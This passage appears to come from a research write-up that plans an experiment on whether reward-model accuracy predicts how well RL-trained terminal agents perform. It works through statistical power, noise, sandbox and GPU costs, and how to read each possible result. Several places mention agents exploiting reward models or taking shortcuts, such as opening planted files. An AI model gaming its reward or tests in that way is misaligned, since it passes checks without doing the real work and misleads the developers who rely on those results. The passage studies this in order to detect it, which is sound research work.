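A study has 80% power if it would detect a real correlation of a given size in 80% of cases. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of reward models required is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

where $r$ is the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives about 14 reward models for a correlation of 0.7, 29 for 0.5 and 85 for 0.3. Read the other way, 17 reward models, the number in RewardBench 2, can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.63. The 13 in Shang and colleagues' experiment need a correlation of about 0.71 for any single policy.

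These numbers assume that researchers measure each agent's success perfectly. In reality, noise hides part of the relationship. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ and the measurement error has one of $\sigma_E$, the correlation appears as

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

TMax gives a rough idea of both. The 9B agent's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a standard error of 1.8 points. Across the 13 task sets that Ivison and colleagues compared, scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, or about 3.5 after subtracting evaluation noise. On Terminal-Bench Lite the corrected figure is 3.1. Reward models may spread the results more or less than task sets do, but 3 points is a reasonable assumption. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as

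$$0.5\times\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{3^2+1.8^2}}\approx0.43$$

and the study needs about 40 reward models instead of 29.

Of the ways to reduce noise in the results, running more evaluations takes the least compute. TMax's standard error comes from three attempts per task. Twelve attempts per task would halve it to 0.9 points. That is about 1,070 attempts in total, less than 1% of the 128,000 in a training run.

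Training also adds noise, because two runs with the same reward model and different random seeds produce different agents. Nobody has published a good estimate of this variation for terminal agents, so the next table assumes 2 points.

| Noise in the results | A correlation of 0.5 appears as | Reward models needed | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 29 | 29 |
| Evaluation, 3 attempts per task | 0.43 | 40 | 40 |
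| Evaluation, 12 attempts per task | 0.48 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 attempts, plus training noise, one run each | 0.40 | 46 | 46 |
| 12 attempts, plus training noise, three runs each | 0.46 | 35 | 105 |

Adding reward models is better than repeating runs for finding a correlation. Under these assumptions, 29 reward models with three runs each would give about 72% power, while 48 reward models with one run each would give 82%, with 48 runs instead of 87. Some repeats are still essential for measuring how much of the difference between two agents is luck. Two extra runs for each of eight of the 48 reward models would be enough to estimate the training noise to within about 20%.

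Even this study would struggle to show that one predictor is better than the other. If the true correlation with success were 0.5 for within-task accuracy and 0.3 for reward variance, and the two predictors correlated with each other at 0.8, the study would detect the difference only about 45% of the time. The rescaled reward models help because they change the variance directly, so measuring its effect doesn't require separating two correlated predictors.

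### What it would cost

| Part of the study | Runs |
|---|---|
| 48 reward models, once each | 48 |
| Two more runs for eight of them | 16 |
| Six pairs with random and systematic errors | 12 |
| Rescaled scores | 4 |
| Test reward | 3 |
| Random reward | 3 |
| Total | 86 |

Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for one run of the 9B agent would cost about 3,150 dollars at the prices of Daytona, a commercial provider. At that rate, a simple study of 29 reward models would cost about 91,000 dollars with one run per model and 274,000 dollars with three. The fuller design described here has 86 runs and would cost about 271,000 dollars, slightly less than the simple study with three runs per model.

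That figure excludes GPU costs. A TMax run uses eight nodes of Nvidia H100s for one to two days, or about 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours at the usual eight GPUs per node. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would add $3,100 to $6,100 per run and $264,000 to $528,000 for the whole study. On a single set of eight nodes, the runs would take three to six months.

The reward models add to the cost. To train them, the researchers must collect up to 100,000 labelled attempts, which takes about four fifths as much sandbox time as a training run. Each reward model must then read 128,000 attempts while its policy trains. At TMax's limit of 65,536 tokens per attempt, that could reach 8.4 billion tokens, so a large commercial model would be an expensive judge. An academic group could avoid most of the sandbox bill by running the containers on its own machines, as the TMax team did for training.

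### Cheaper designs

A smaller policy reduces the GPU bill but not necessarily the sandbox bill, which depends on how many attempts the agent makes and how long they last. The 4B version of TMax is a good candidate. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 33.6% to 54.3%, a larger gain than the 9B version's, so differences between reward models have plenty of room to show. The 2B version reached only 5.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, too close to zero to compare agents well. However, a weaker agent may never discover the shortcuts that a stronger one would exploit, so a flawed reward model could look safe.

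Shorter runs reduce every cost, and a 100-step run would need about 630 dollars of sandbox time. But early results can be misleading because overoptimisation and exploits often appear later. A compromise is to run all 48 reward models for 100 steps, then continue 16 of them, chosen at random, to step 500. That would cost about 71,000 dollars in sandbox time and show whether the early ranking lasts. Continuing only the best 16 would cost the same and miss reward models that start slowly.

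Developers can also stop each attempt early. When Yao and colleagues cut attempts off at turn 40, the average length fell from 60.2 turns to 37.3. Stopping early changes the question, however, because the reward models then evaluate unfinished work, and one that does this well may not be good at evaluating complete attempts.

Finally, a study could compare just two reward models that differ in one respect, such as the amount of label noise. With the noise assumed above, detecting a three-point difference would take about ten runs with each, or 63,000 dollars of sandbox time. This would give a much firmer answer about those two reward models than SWE-RM's single pair of runs did, but it would provide little evidence about whether accuracy predicts success in general.

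### What each result would mean

| Result | What the researchers would see | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy predicts success | Success rises with accuracy across the whole range, including the more accurate half | Choose the most accurate reward model |
| Accuracy predicts success up to a threshold | Success rises at first, then stays within about two points | Pass the threshold, then choose by cost and resistance to exploits |
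| Another measure predicts better | It beats accuracy in the main set, and changing it directly changes the agent | Choose by that measure |
| Nothing measured beforehand predicts success | Repeated runs agree, but no predictor explains why agents differ | Test candidates in short training runs |
| There is nothing to predict | Agents differ no more than repeated runs with one reward model do | Choose the cheapest reward model in this range |

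The last two results have very different consequences, but they would look the same in a study without repeated runs, because all the correlations would be near zero in both.

*RoboReward* (2026) is an example of the first result. It used learned reward models to train simulated robots and found a strong positive correlation between the models' accuracy on held-out attempts and the robots' performance. It measured accuracy by how close each score was to the correct one, which is a stricter test than ranking two attempts correctly. RewardBench 2 looks more like the second result, because training results differed little among decent reward models built on the same base.

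A threshold would be hard to establish. The more accurate half of the main set has 24 reward models, enough to detect only correlations of about 0.55 or more, so a flat line could mean that the study was too small. To support a threshold, the researchers would have to show that the confidence interval for the slope excludes any difference large enough to matter, such as two points of task success between the least and most accurate reward models in that half.

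A null result has similar limits. With 48 reward models, an observed correlation below 0.25 would rule out one of 0.5 on the same scale, but only a correlation near zero would rule out 0.3. Showing that accuracy barely matters would take well over 85 reward models.

The answer could also depend on whether success means passing the tests or passing them without shortcuts. If the agents trained with the most accurate reward models passed more tests but also opened the planted files most often, developers would need labels that mark shortcuts as failures.

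An experiment with one starting policy can't settle the question for all policies, because the best reward model can depend on what the policy already does. If the main study finds a clear pattern, the first follow-up should retest about 15 of its reward models with a policy from another model family. Fifteen would be too few to detect a weak or moderate correlation, but enough to show whether the best and worst reward models swap ranks.
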